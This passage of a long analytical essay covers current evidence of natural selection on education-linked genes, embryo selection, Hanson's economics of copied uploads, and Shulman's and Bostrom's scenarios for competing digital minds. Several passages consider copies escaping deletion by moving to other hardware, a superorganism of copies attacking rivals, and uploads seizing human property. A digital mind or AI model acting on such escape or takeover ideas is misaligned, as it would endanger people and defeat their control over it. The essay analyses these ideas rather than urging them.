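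Kong and colleagues also compared people born in different decades to look for the resulting fall in the score. A simple comparison exaggerates the fall, because high scorers live longer and so were overrepresented among the elderly people who gave samples. Among people born from 1940 onwards, the average fell by 0.012 standard deviations per decade. A separate calculation from family sizes and parents' ages gave 0.0104. The researchers' final estimate was about 0.010 per decade for the whole period from 1910 to 1990.

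That score accounts for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If genes account for 30%, and the unmeasured variants behave like the measured ones, the full genetic component is falling almost three times as fast as the score. Kong and colleagues convert this to a loss of about 0.3 IQ points per decade. Over much of the same period, measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade. Most researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in how people live.

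British data show a similar pattern. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, compared 33 genetic scores with family size among 409,629 people of European descent. Selection generally favoured variants that predict lower earnings, less education and worse health. The averages of several scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over thirty years of births. The researchers' explanation is that people with higher potential earnings can afford more children but also give up more income by looking after them. They expected the loss of income to matter most to poorer people and single parents, and selection was stronger in both groups.

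Evidence from the United States supported the explanation less well. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, studied 8,827 white participants from the survey Beauchamp used, and covered three generations by counting the participants' siblings, children and grandchildren. Selection was stronger among poorer and unmarried people, as the explanation predicts, but not clearly stronger among less educated people or younger parents. It worked in the same direction in all three generations, so small effects have probably accumulated. After correcting for the weakness of the scores, they estimate that selection lowers average IQ by about 0.6 points per generation, a figure they call a guess.

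A 2026 study from Taiwan used a different method, comparing 509,817 variants across age groups in 72,635 Han Taiwanese people aged 24 to 70. Neuroscience News' *Study Reveals Ongoing Natural Selection in Modern Humans* reports that Jing-Lian Chen and colleagues found 168 variants whose frequency differed with age more than expected without selection. Most were rarer in younger generations. About 90% of the 168 were very rare, and 71 are known or probable causes of disease. This is the ordinary removal of harmful mutations. The method identifies individual variants and does not give a single rate for a trait such as education.

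### What the scores cannot separate

A person's education score reflects more than the effect of their own genes. Parents pass on genetic variants, and their genes also affect the home they provide. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tests for this with 1,095 sets of mother, father and child. A child one standard deviation higher on the education score did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. Adjusting for the parents' scores reduced this difference by about a third, to 0.22. Genetic similarity between the parents could also contribute to that reduction.

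The Icelandic decline is still real, because variants become rarer if the people who carry them have fewer children, whatever the reason. But it probably affects schooling or IQ less than the scores suggest, because some of what the scores predict comes from the family. Volunteers for the British study were not typical of the population, and when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reweighted them to match it, the selection effects grew by 48% on average. Most of these studies also cover only people of European ancestry. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a 2023 review, finds conflicting data even on the direction of selection for income and education.

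The direction of selection can change with society. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the national population register for people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout. Among men born since the 1950s, those with more education had more children, so selection on schooling ran in opposite directions in men and women. The register misses some fathers, which may exaggerate the male pattern, and the study has no genetic data.

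Over a much longer period, selection may have favoured the variants that are now becoming rarer in Iceland. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) reports a long-term rise in the genetic predictor of schooling. Almost all of this rise happened before schools existed, and many of the same variants also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so nobody knows which trait selection was acting on. According to the Indian Express article *Humans are still evolving, major DNA study suggests*, the study sampled nearly 16,000 ancient and modern people and found 479 variants under selection. The article also quotes the geneticist Sasha Gusev, who thinks the findings still require "a leap of faith". If the rise is real, a century of decline in Iceland is weak evidence about how humans will evolve.

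### Will larger families take over?

Selection on education is a side effect of selection on fertility. If the tendency to have children is heritable, birth rates should eventually recover, because people from large families will make up a growing share of each generation.

United Nations forecasters assume that fertility settles around some long-run level once a country has moved to small families. In *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page instead assume that children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their forecast, birth rates rise again and world population grows larger than the UN expects.

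A rough calculation shows how fast this might happen. Suppose women average 1.5 children, with a variance of 1.5. The average child then comes from a family of 2.5 children, one more than the average woman has. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* puts the genetic share of variation in fertility at about 0.15, based on a study of birth intervals. If children inherit that share of the difference, fertility rises by 0.15 children per generation. At that rate, fertility would return to 2.1 in four generations, or more than a century, if nothing else lowered it.

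Samuel Arenberg and colleagues argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) that children may not keep their parents' habits often enough to sustain long-term population growth. A group averaging four children per couple has to retain half of them to avoid shrinking, and a group averaging three has to retain two-thirds. They add that fertility is falling even in high-fertility groups. Among Estonian women with primary education, for example, fertility peaked at 2.8 children for those born in 1959 and declined among those born after 1970.

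Both sides agree that heritable fertility pushes birth rates upwards, but they disagree about whether the push is strong enough to bring about a recovery. Genes explain little of the variation in fertility, though they are inherited reliably. Religion and upbringing can explain far more, but children can abandon them. A recovery driven by genes therefore looks likely only if the culture around family size stops changing for several generations, which has not happened since the nineteenth century.

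### Culture and design move faster

Tim Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine think culture now shapes human lives more than genes do. They proposed in 2025 that humans are in the middle of a transition from genetic to cultural inheritance (Starr 2026, *Human Evolution May Be Undergoing a Major Shift*). Glasses correct poor sight, and caesarean sections save mothers whose babies are too large for the birth canal. Such cultural solutions arrive long before genetic ones could evolve, and they remove the selection that would have produced the genetic ones. Culture can also create selection. The ability to digest milk in adulthood probably evolved because people's ancestors kept herds.

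Deliberate genetic change could also alter humans faster than natural selection does. In IVF, clinics often create several embryos and can test them before choosing one to implant. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) recounts that doctors first used such tests to avoid single-gene diseases, then to find embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes and, in some places, to choose a child's sex. Polygenic scores make it possible to choose embryos for traits that many genes influence.

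Embryos from one couple vary in a polygenic score about 0.71 times as much as the whole population does, so the highest of five is expected to score about 0.82 standard deviations above their average. At the Icelandic rate, natural selection would take roughly 820 years to move the education score that far. Kong and colleagues found that one standard deviation was associated with 3.8 IQ points, so the expected gain from choosing that embryo is about 3 points, or nearer 2 if the family environment inflates the score by a third.

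| Cause of change | Direction | Time to shift average IQ by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on the variants in the Icelandic score | Down | About 790 years |
| Selection on all relevant variants, by extrapolation | Down | About 100 years |
| Changes in how people live (the Flynn effect) | Up | About 10 years |
| Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos | Up | One generation, only in families that do it |

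If parents chose this way for about 4% of births, they would cancel the fall in the Icelandic score. Use is far below that level. By 2025 a few American companies were selling polygenic embryo tests, mostly for disease risk, and some also offered predictions of intelligence. In 2026 people were still debating whether governments should ban such tests or allow them with precautions. IVF is expensive and physically demanding, and it often yields fewer than five usable embryos.

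Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, twin girls, in 2018. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. A third child was born from the same project, and by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another. By then, start-ups such as Preventive and Manhattan Genomics had raised money for research. Editing complex traits would be much harder than disabling one gene, because thousands of variants each contribute a little and researchers rarely know which ones cause the effect.

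Design has barely begun to replace selection. Choosing among embryos only sorts existing variation, and it doesn't change how many children the parents have. In Price's terms it works through transmission, because the child differs from its parents in a chosen direction. Transhumanists hoped for that kind of change, but schools, medicine and computers have so far produced far more of it than gene editing has.

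### Hanson's dream time

Hanson thinks the conditions that allow all this are a brief exception. In *This Is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on *Overcoming Bias*, he contrasts the present with the lives of foragers and farmers, most of whom lived near subsistence. A belief or habit that wasted resources could leave them with fewer surviving children. People in rich countries can now have beliefs and habits that don't improve their fitness, and hardly suffer for it. He expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence again, and to be well adapted to it.

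Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom put economic growth at about 3% a year and population growth at just over 1%. An economy that grew 3% a year for 2,000 years would end up about 5 × 10²⁵ times larger, which looks physically impossible. Once economic growth slows, any group that keeps multiplying pushes average income down towards the Malthusian condition, in which income is near the cost of staying alive. Minds that could copy themselves might reach that condition within years.

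The conclusion is less secure for biological humans. It requires some lineages to keep wanting many children, pass that desire on reliably and remain free to act on it. Arenberg and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the desire would be passed on reliably, and a government could take away the freedom to act on it. Even if average living standards were low, families with few children could stay rich if their property remained secure. Hanson may well be right about what eventually happens if nobody intervenes, but it could take longer than recorded history.

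### Is culture drifting?

Hanson has since become more worried about the dream itself. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Quillette*, he argues that cultures stay adapted only if there are many of them and the ones that fail disappear or change. The world once had many peasant cultures, which famine, disease and war regularly tested. It now has a few very large ones that rarely fail, increasingly resemble one another and change their norms faster. Because little selection corrects these changes, he expects many to be harmful. Low fertility is his main example. He thinks insular groups that still have large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, may eventually replace the mainstream.

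Waring and Wood think the same rapid cultural change is solving problems. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people can test some kinds of culture much faster than others. A household soon notices if its heating fails, and a firm with bad methods loses customers. But if a whole society adopts a norm that halves its next generation, the harm takes decades to appear, and by then there may be no comparable society without that norm. Hanson accepts that competition still improves technology and business, but he worries about norms and values shared across a whole culture.

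Low fertility is weaker evidence for drift than he suggests. Cheap contraception, expensive housing and better jobs for women would reduce births even if nobody's values had changed. Nobody has a measure of selection on cultures comparable to the Icelandic one for genes, so it is hard to show that selection has weakened or by how much.

A more basic objection is that fitness is a poor test of a culture. Many people would call the spread of women's education moral progress even if it lowered the birth rate. Hanson can reply that values need people to hold them, and that a culture that keeps shrinking will be replaced by one that doesn't. That is a good reason to care whether a culture can sustain itself, but a much weaker reason to want the culture that multiplies fastest. A society that settled at two children per couple would already sustain itself.

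## What would selection favour if minds could be copied?

Uploaded minds could return to subsistence living far sooner than biological humans, because anyone with a spare computer could copy a trained adult mind. Hanson (1994) concluded in *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, that copying would make selection a powerful influence on human values again, and that selection would favour people who are glad to be alive even when life is short and hard.

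### From cheap copying to low wages

The argument starts from the idea that brains may be easier to copy than to understand. Programmers who know the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. In the same way, engineers who knew how brain cells respond to one another could make uploads without knowing how to build a mind from scratch. Human abilities would therefore remain valuable, and investors would have good reason to fund uploads.

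Hanson imagines a contract lawyer, already an upload, who doesn't care either way about having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to find its own job and wouldn't get the original's spouse or paintings. She might still agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops only when lawyers' pay has dropped to the least she would accept.

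Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but that would hardly matter as long as the willing ones were too numerous to agree to keep wages up. Their copies could meet all the demand for lawyers, and pay would fall to nearly the lowest that any capable upload would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose. If no upload knew a trade, one could borrow money to learn it and then make copies of itself. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because their work needs an ordinary body.

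A rough calculation shows how fast incomes could fall. Suppose the number of uploads doubles every month for a year, while the output of the economy doubles once. By the end of the year, 4,096 (2¹²) times as many uploads share twice as much output, so output per head has fallen by a factor of 2,048. In practice the fall would stop sooner, because an upload that can't pay for its hardware can't run. If income per head began at 100 times the cost of running a mind, and both the uploads and the economy grew at steady rates, it would reach that cost in a little over seven months.

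This calculation assumes that output doesn't depend on the number of workers. But uploads would be workers, and some of them would build more computers. In his later book, Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, mostly because of population growth. Despite this growth, wages still end up near the cost of running a mind as long as copying is unrestricted, because anyone who can hire out a mind for more than it costs to run has a reason to make another.

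Moving into space would not help for long either. Bostrom points out that even expansion in every direction at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, because the total volume reached grows with the cube of the time elapsed. Between year 100 and year 200, that volume would grow eightfold. A population growing at just over 2% a year would match that increase, and one that doubled every year would grow about 10³⁰-fold. For the same reason, Bostrom thinks a government that guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

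### Selection among the willing

Wages could stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks a copy worth making, or when they reach subsistence, below which an upload would become too unproductive to cover its own costs. Few people who are good at their jobs today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed as they are, uploads' reluctance to copy themselves would keep wages well above that level.

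But Hanson expects the population's values to change. The people willing to accept the least would have the most copies, and soon most uploads would share the values of the few original uploads whose values were most extreme. In the Price equation, almost all of this change comes from the covariance between willingness and number of copies. It requires only the variety that already exists among people, not mutation or persuasion. Once the most willing types had taken over, further change would depend on values drifting with age or adjusting to hardship.

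Lenders could speed up this selection. Capable people with extreme and pliable values would be the most likely to repay a loan, so lenders would look for them in advance rather than wait for everyone else to fail.

Hanson expects selection to favour, in the long run, the lineages of uploads that earn the highest return on everything they invest in, including copies, new skills and rest. An upload that made copies just because it liked having them around would become common for a while, but its lineage would end up poorer. Some leisure would survive, to the extent that it makes workers more productive. Uploads would compete on wages per unit of work done, so one that works twice as well could charge twice as much per hour.

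The same reasoning applies to attitudes to death. A new copy might have a small chance of earning a lot and a large chance of running out of money and losing its computer. Uploads who regard that as death would decline the risk. Others would compare it to getting drunk and forgetting a party, because they would lose only their experience since the last copy. Hanson thinks selection would favour the second attitude. Selection would probably also work against the desire to raise children, because copying a trained adult costs much less than raising a child.

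Luck could matter as much as values. If scanning a brain is expensive and copying the result is cheap, the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every kind of job before anyone else is uploaded, and their experience and reputation would help them keep those jobs. In a message to the Extropian list, Hanson (2000) expected companies to create most of the first uploads, since uploads would become profitable long before most people could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Most future minds might then descend from the people those companies happened to choose.

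### What *The Age of Em* predicts

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded the article into a description of a society of uploads, which Hanson calls ems. Once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Uploads would typically run about a thousand times faster than human brains, so the period he describes, which might last only a year or two, would feel like millennia to them.

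In the book, a clan is all the copies of one person. Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages, and the people they were copied from to be as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. The copies are workaholics who love their jobs and work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. They are smarter, more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than people today, and more likely to marry, be religious and get up early. Clans invest, bargain and vote as units, and are legally responsible for what their members do. They can also advise each member using the records of many nearly identical lives.

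At any given moment, most uploads would be "spurs", copies made to do a short task, often lasting about an hour. Afterwards they would end or retire to run at a very slow speed. Spurs might cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn is usually lost. According to The Age of Em's *Introduction*, uploads deciding whether to end a spur would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than think of it as dying. They would worry much more about the theft of a copy of their mind, because the thief could torture it or put it to work.

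Hanson derives some of these predictions from the economics of copying and extrapolates others from present-day patterns. The table groups them by what each requires beyond free copying and open competition.

| Prediction | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of running a mind | Enough capable uploads will work for that pay |
| A few people supply most of the workers | Differences in productivity last, and one person's copies can do many jobs |
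| There are about 1,000 important clans | Employers want roughly that much variety |
| Uploads work about 12 hours a day | Emulated brains still tire, and no adjustment removes the need for rest |
| Most are married and religious | Traits that go with productivity today still do so among copies |
| Most accept the ending of short-lived copies | Such copies save money, and some capable people don't mind |
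| Biological humans live well on their investments | Property law survives thousands of subjective years |

The prediction about wages is the most secure, and the one about marriage and religion is among the weakest. Married people might be more productive now for reasons that would hardly apply to someone whose closest companions are copies of a work team.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson often infers how uploads would behave from how people usually behave, while also saying that only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people would have many copies. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people available, humble workers with hardly any personal life. A review on the blog Computational Complexity (2016) raises almost the opposite doubt, that emulated humans might not be as rational as Hanson expects. Caplan's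 objection is stronger in the long run, because the competition that multiplies uploads also makes them less typical of humanity.

Caplan also questions the last row of the table. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, humans would have a 40% chance of losing everything each year. He thinks the uploads would be too docile to do this, but the calculation shows how much security humans would need in a society that changes so fast. Hanson compares humans to retirees, whom younger people rarely rob because doing so would threaten laws that everyone relies on. It is hard to know how far that protection would extend to people who contribute no work and think a thousand times more slowly.

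### Can a life near subsistence be good?

Hanson replies to people who find this future appalling that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, have lived near subsistence. Uploads would be poor too, but more comfortable. They need not be hungry, ill or dirty, and they could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Since almost everyone would be poor, poverty would not carry the stigma it has in rich countries. Many would remember agreeing to the work before they were copied. He writes in The Age of Em that "to most ems [uploads], it seems good to be an em."

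The historical comparison barely supports his case. On Econlib, Caplan asks whether middle-class parents would feel better about their child's future poverty if they heard that most animals had been just as poor. A better argument is that low pay need not mean suffering if it no longer brings hunger, illness and pain.

Hanson thinks employers would seldom use pain to motivate uploads, because advanced industries seldom use it now. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers used pain. Soviet nuclear scientists couldn't quit, feared execution if they failed, and built the bomb quickly. An upload's comfort may therefore depend less on technology than on whether the upload can leave its job.

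A good mood among workers could also be misleading. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), describes a firm that gives one upload a holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of that upload, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holidays and starts work cheerfully, yet 99.9% of the uploads are working at any moment. If surveyed, the uploads would say they were satisfied with their leisure, though nearly all of them would be deleted before they had any more.

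Alexander accepts that if selection produced people who were truly happy working eighteen hours a day, it would be hard to object on utilitarian grounds. He still thinks people may defend their own values, even if those values are provincial. He worries more about adjustments that would give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or let employers control the workers' sense of reward. Uploads changed in that way might never want leisure.

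If such workers approve of their lives, that is some evidence that their lives are good for them. It is much weaker evidence that people today should want this future, since minds that would have disapproved left few copies. The workers also might not approve. Assadi notes that digital minds might become better workers by enjoying work more or by being more afraid of doing it badly, and an employer who looked only at output could not tell which had happened.

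### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

In Hanson's account, uploads accept the ending of a copy mainly because they don't think of it as dying. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, a research organization concerned with advanced AI, considers uploads that would accept it for their group's sake even if they did think of it as dying. He calls such a group a superorganism, meaning a set of minds so closely aligned that selection acts on the group and members will sacrifice themselves for it.

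A superorganism would get more work out of each computer. People are far more productive when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored, so a group could save an upload at its best, copy that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. A self-concerned upload would want to keep running and might try to escape.

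The larger advantage may be in learning. A superorganism could teach a million copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way, though most would probably cause mental illness or impairment. It could also profit from its discoveries without relying on patents. A newly improved upload that copied itself freely would drive its own wages down to subsistence, but copies with shared goals could limit their numbers and keep their wages high.

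The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s how selection can favour a costly act if it helps relatives. A disposition to help tends to spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper's reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness here measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same heritable disposition. For full siblings *r* is usually one half. For exact copies it is 1, so any sacrifice that produces a net gain passes the test.

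Suppose a tired upload could earn enough in its remaining time to pay for one new copy, and a fresh replacement on the same computer could earn enough for 1.2. Then *c* is 1 and *b* is 1.2. If the replacement were an exact copy, *rb* would be 1.2, and a disposition to accept deletion would spread. If it were only as closely related as a sibling, *rb* would be 0.6 and the disposition would die out. With a threefold gain in output, which is the size Shulman has in mind, the disposition would spread even among siblings.

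Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions become common, but it doesn't make anyone willing to die. An upload with an ordinary fear of death would resist deletion even when *r* is 1. Shulman therefore looks for people who might be willing from the start. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. An upload that plans to become two copies and cares equally about both would have a reason to encourage loyalty between them, even if it cared about no one else.

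Perfect cooperation among copies of one person could make war between lineages more likely. The copies' relatedness (*r*) to copies of anyone else is about zero, so selection favours helping those others only if they give something back. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That prospect would deter people who care about their own survival. A superorganism made up of copies could use what it captured to rebuild its population from saved copies, and might regard the losses as ordinary deletions.

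### How far uploads resemble cells in a body

Selection has produced close cooperation of this kind before. Single cells joined into bodies, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies in which most members never breed. Biologists call these steps major transitions because units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole.

A body usually grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells start out with the same genes. Skin cells can die by the million without those genes being lost, because egg or sperm cells pass them on. A saved upload could play the same part as the egg, while its working copies did their jobs and disappeared. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists five properties of a superorganism: communication, unity of action, little heritable variation within the group,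 a common fate, and ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour. Copies of one upload could communicate and act together at least as well as people do, but they are less certain to have the other three properties.

Variation would start to return as soon as the copies had different experiences. An upload that makes a copy passes on everything it has learned, including any new doubts about the group, whereas what happens to a liver cell is not passed on through the egg. Relatedness would then fall below 1. A copy that came to care mostly about itself, and made more copies, would be like a cancer cell. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a limited time and restore the saved version, which would keep variation low but lose what the copy learned.

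A common fate is even harder to guarantee. A liver cell can't leave the body and live on its own, but an upload that escaped to another computer would still have all its skills and could sell them. A thief could also take a copy by force. Members of a superorganism would share a fate only while the group controlled all the hardware they could reach.

Cells in complex bodies have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve ways of suppressing disloyal neighbours, while the first uploads would have minds that evolved among people who were seldom genetically identical. Identical twins have a genetic relatedness (*r*) of 1, but they do not routinely die for each other. Hanson cites evidence that twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and expects members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. However, a group of uploads could test a saved mind's loyalty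 in a thousand staged situations before letting it do anything important, which no body can do with its cells.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that copies of the same trained worker would coordinate more easily, but he thinks contracts and property could provide most of the gains at lower cost. Uploads would not need to be devoted to a group to agree, before copying, that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. They would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people. He also points out that organisms and firms share values on a small scale much more successfully than species or nations do on a large one.

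His most specific objection is that copies adapt to different jobs, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version would have to choose one that is fairly good at everything, and specialists could beat it at each job. Bodies avoid this problem because liver and nerve cells use different parts of the same genome, so the egg already contains the instructions for both. A superorganism could save a separate version for each job, but then their values might diverge too.

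Hanson probably has the better argument about ordinary production, since contracts already let people with different values work together on a huge scale. Shulman's case is stronger where nobody can enforce a contract, as in war, piracy and rivalry between states. They could both be right if most uploads worked for wages under ordinary law, while armies and police forces consisted of enormous numbers of copies of a few thoroughly tested minds. Even a small superorganism like that could set the rules for everyone else.

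### What would block the argument

The prediction of low wages fails if something prevents unrestricted copying. The bioethicist James Hughes, who had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", argued in a 2006 email debate with Hanson that governments should redistribute wealth and slow the transition. Hanson replied that uploads could earn far more than their running costs only if governments prevented most possible uploads from existing, with controls much harsher than China's limits on births. A cap on the total population would keep wages up, but copies of the most competitive people could still fill all the places, so preventing selection would also require a limit on the number of copies of each person.

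Redistribution raises the question of who is poor. An upload that has been copied many times has very little money, though its clan of copies may be enormously rich. A human has far more money than any upload but needs far more to stay alive. Hanson wanted Hughes to say which of them should pay. Hughes could reasonably answer that a basic income would protect everyone, but it would last only if the number of claimants were limited.

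Ownership of copies would change what selection favours without stopping it. In the story of the contract lawyer, the upload decides whether to make a copy, so selection favours people who find hard lives worth living. If a company decides, the upload's opinion matters only if it affects the work. In a second Econlib (2016) post, Caplan argues that the people who create uploads could choose docile personalities, run a few dozen copies under threat of death to see how much they can do, and then demand that much from all the others. Hanson thinks enslaving workers who already earn barely more than they cost would bring little profit. That would be true if free and enslaved workers produced the same amount, but Caplan argues that fear could make the slaves produce more.

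The most serious obstacle is that artificial minds may arrive before uploads. Hanson titled his 1994 article "If Uploads Come First", and wrote that the consequences he described might no longer apply once AI reached human level at a competitive cost. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that AI developed by other methods will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads appear.

Hanson thought AI might take centuries to reach human ability, compared with about one century for uploading, because AI researchers he met told him their own fields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years. Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex that larger surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years, and that Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists how long uploading would take. Alexander also argued that engineers usually build their own solution before they can copy a biological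 one, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

Progress in 2025 and 2026 strongly supports Alexander's side. By October 2026, AI systems not based on brain emulation were writing much of the code at some of the companies that develop them and contributing to mathematical research. Nobody had emulated a human brain. AI had not yet replaced human workers across the economy, which is what Hanson's condition concerns, and progress could still stall. But it now looks unlikely that uploads will come first, while AI is still less than halfway to human ability.

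The economics of copying would still apply after that change of order, because an AI system is also software that its owner can run many times. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument about superorganisms to both kinds of mind. Hanson's description of the workers is much less likely to hold. His uploads enjoy hard lives because they descend from the few people who would agree to such lives, and they keep human feelings because nobody knows how to remove them. An AI might never have had a lowest acceptable wage, so its price could fall to the cost of computing without any selection for contentment. The traits that spread would then depend on which designs companies started with and which versions they chose to run.

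## Could selection remove consciousness and enjoyment?

Hanson's uploads stay recognizably human because nobody knows how to take a mind apart. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers two scenarios for what competition might do once people learn how. In one, minds gradually lose consciousness, meaning they stop having experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. In the other, they stay conscious but lose everything they enjoy. He doesn't predict either, and he thinks we have no strong reason to assume that competition would or wouldn't lead to such outcomes. His aim is to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things worth having.

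### Minds assembled from bought parts

In Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload and copy themselves, while researchers learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module for its accounts instead of maintaining the ability itself. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs.

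Each purchase makes sense by itself. An upload that prefers to do its own arithmetic, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, costs more to run for the same output, so cheaper competitors displace it over time. These competitors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or systems about as complex as a person but organized very differently.

Bostrom worries that none of the successors would feel anything. He doesn't mind that they would be machines, because he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. Companies and states are more complex than any person, yet most people value them only for what they do for people. A civilization made up entirely of such things could be far richer and cleverer than ours but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom compares such a society to "a Disneyland without children" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where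 he returns to the scenario in chapter 11, on worlds without a single dominant power.

The comparison with companies is imperfect because employees communicate slowly, mostly by talking and writing, while Bostrom's modules could exchange signals at high bandwidth, as the parts of a brain do. A colony of modules might therefore be conscious even if a company isn't. A module copied from a large part of a human brain might also have experiences of its own. In either case, consciousness could survive even if human-like minds disappeared.

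### Conscious work without joy

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds still have experiences, but humour, love, games, art and friendship become rare or vanish. Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that such activities might stop being useful. The fittest mind might work intensely and without a break at some repetitive task to improve the eighth decimal place of a measure of output.

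The two scenarios depend on different premises, and observation could settle only some of them.

| Scenario | Premise | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Nobody stops the cheapest producers from spreading | Empirical |
| Outsourcers | Mental abilities can work outside the mind they came from | Empirical |
| Outsourcers | Buying an ability costs less than keeping it, even with translation and checking | Empirical |
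| Outsourcers | The resulting assemblies have no experiences | Partly philosophical |
| All work | Time spent on enjoyment costs more output than it restores | Empirical |
| All work | The most productive work is not itself enjoyable | Empirical, if anyone can tell what a mind feels |
| All work | A conscious life without love, play or art is worth much less | A value judgement |

If minds could be copied while freshly rested, as Shulman describes, the copies would need little leisure, which supports Bostrom's fear. But a copy that ran for only an hour might never get bored, so even repetitive work need not feel like drudgery.

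### Would play survive as a signal?

People already do many things that seem useless, and selection hasn't stopped them. Modern conditions can't explain this, because our Pleistocene ancestors also did many of these things, and other animals put on displays too. One explanation Bostrom considers is that such behaviour is a costly signal, a display that is hard to fake. A peacock's large tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens that prefer large tails get fitter mates. Human displays can advertise wit, wealth, powerful allies or readiness to fight.

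If future minds had to prove their qualities to one another, play or even consciousness might survive as proof, much as the peacock's tail does. Suppose any peacock gains 10 units if peahens take it to be fit, and a large tail takes 4 units from a fit bird and 12 from a sick one. Growing the tail then leaves a fit bird 6 units better off and a sick one 2 units worse off, so the tail remains a reliable sign of fitness.

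Bostrom finds this hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons for doubt:

- Many of the displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying, without mates.
- Future minds may have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already pay more attention to bank statements than to expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly. If an audit cost a fit mind 1 unit and a poor one couldn't pass, fit minds would gain 9 units by using auditors, compared with 6 from display.
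- Some costly signals are not worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying vast amounts of their own wealth in public.

The first doubt is fairly weak, because minds that copy themselves would still want employers and allies. The second is more serious, though audits would have drawbacks. An upload might not want a stranger examining its trade secrets, and an auditor can certify only what somebody knows how to measure. Minds might therefore still use displays to show qualities such as loyalty or originality. But nothing would ensure that the performer enjoyed these displays, and an unconscious system might be able to put them on.

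### What programs and living things have discarded

The outsourcing scenario rests on the more general idea that a lineage which can get a function from elsewhere will stop maintaining its own. The closest test in software is Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray describes starting it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The system introduced occasional random errors. When memory filled up, it deleted programs, starting with those that were old or made many mistakes.

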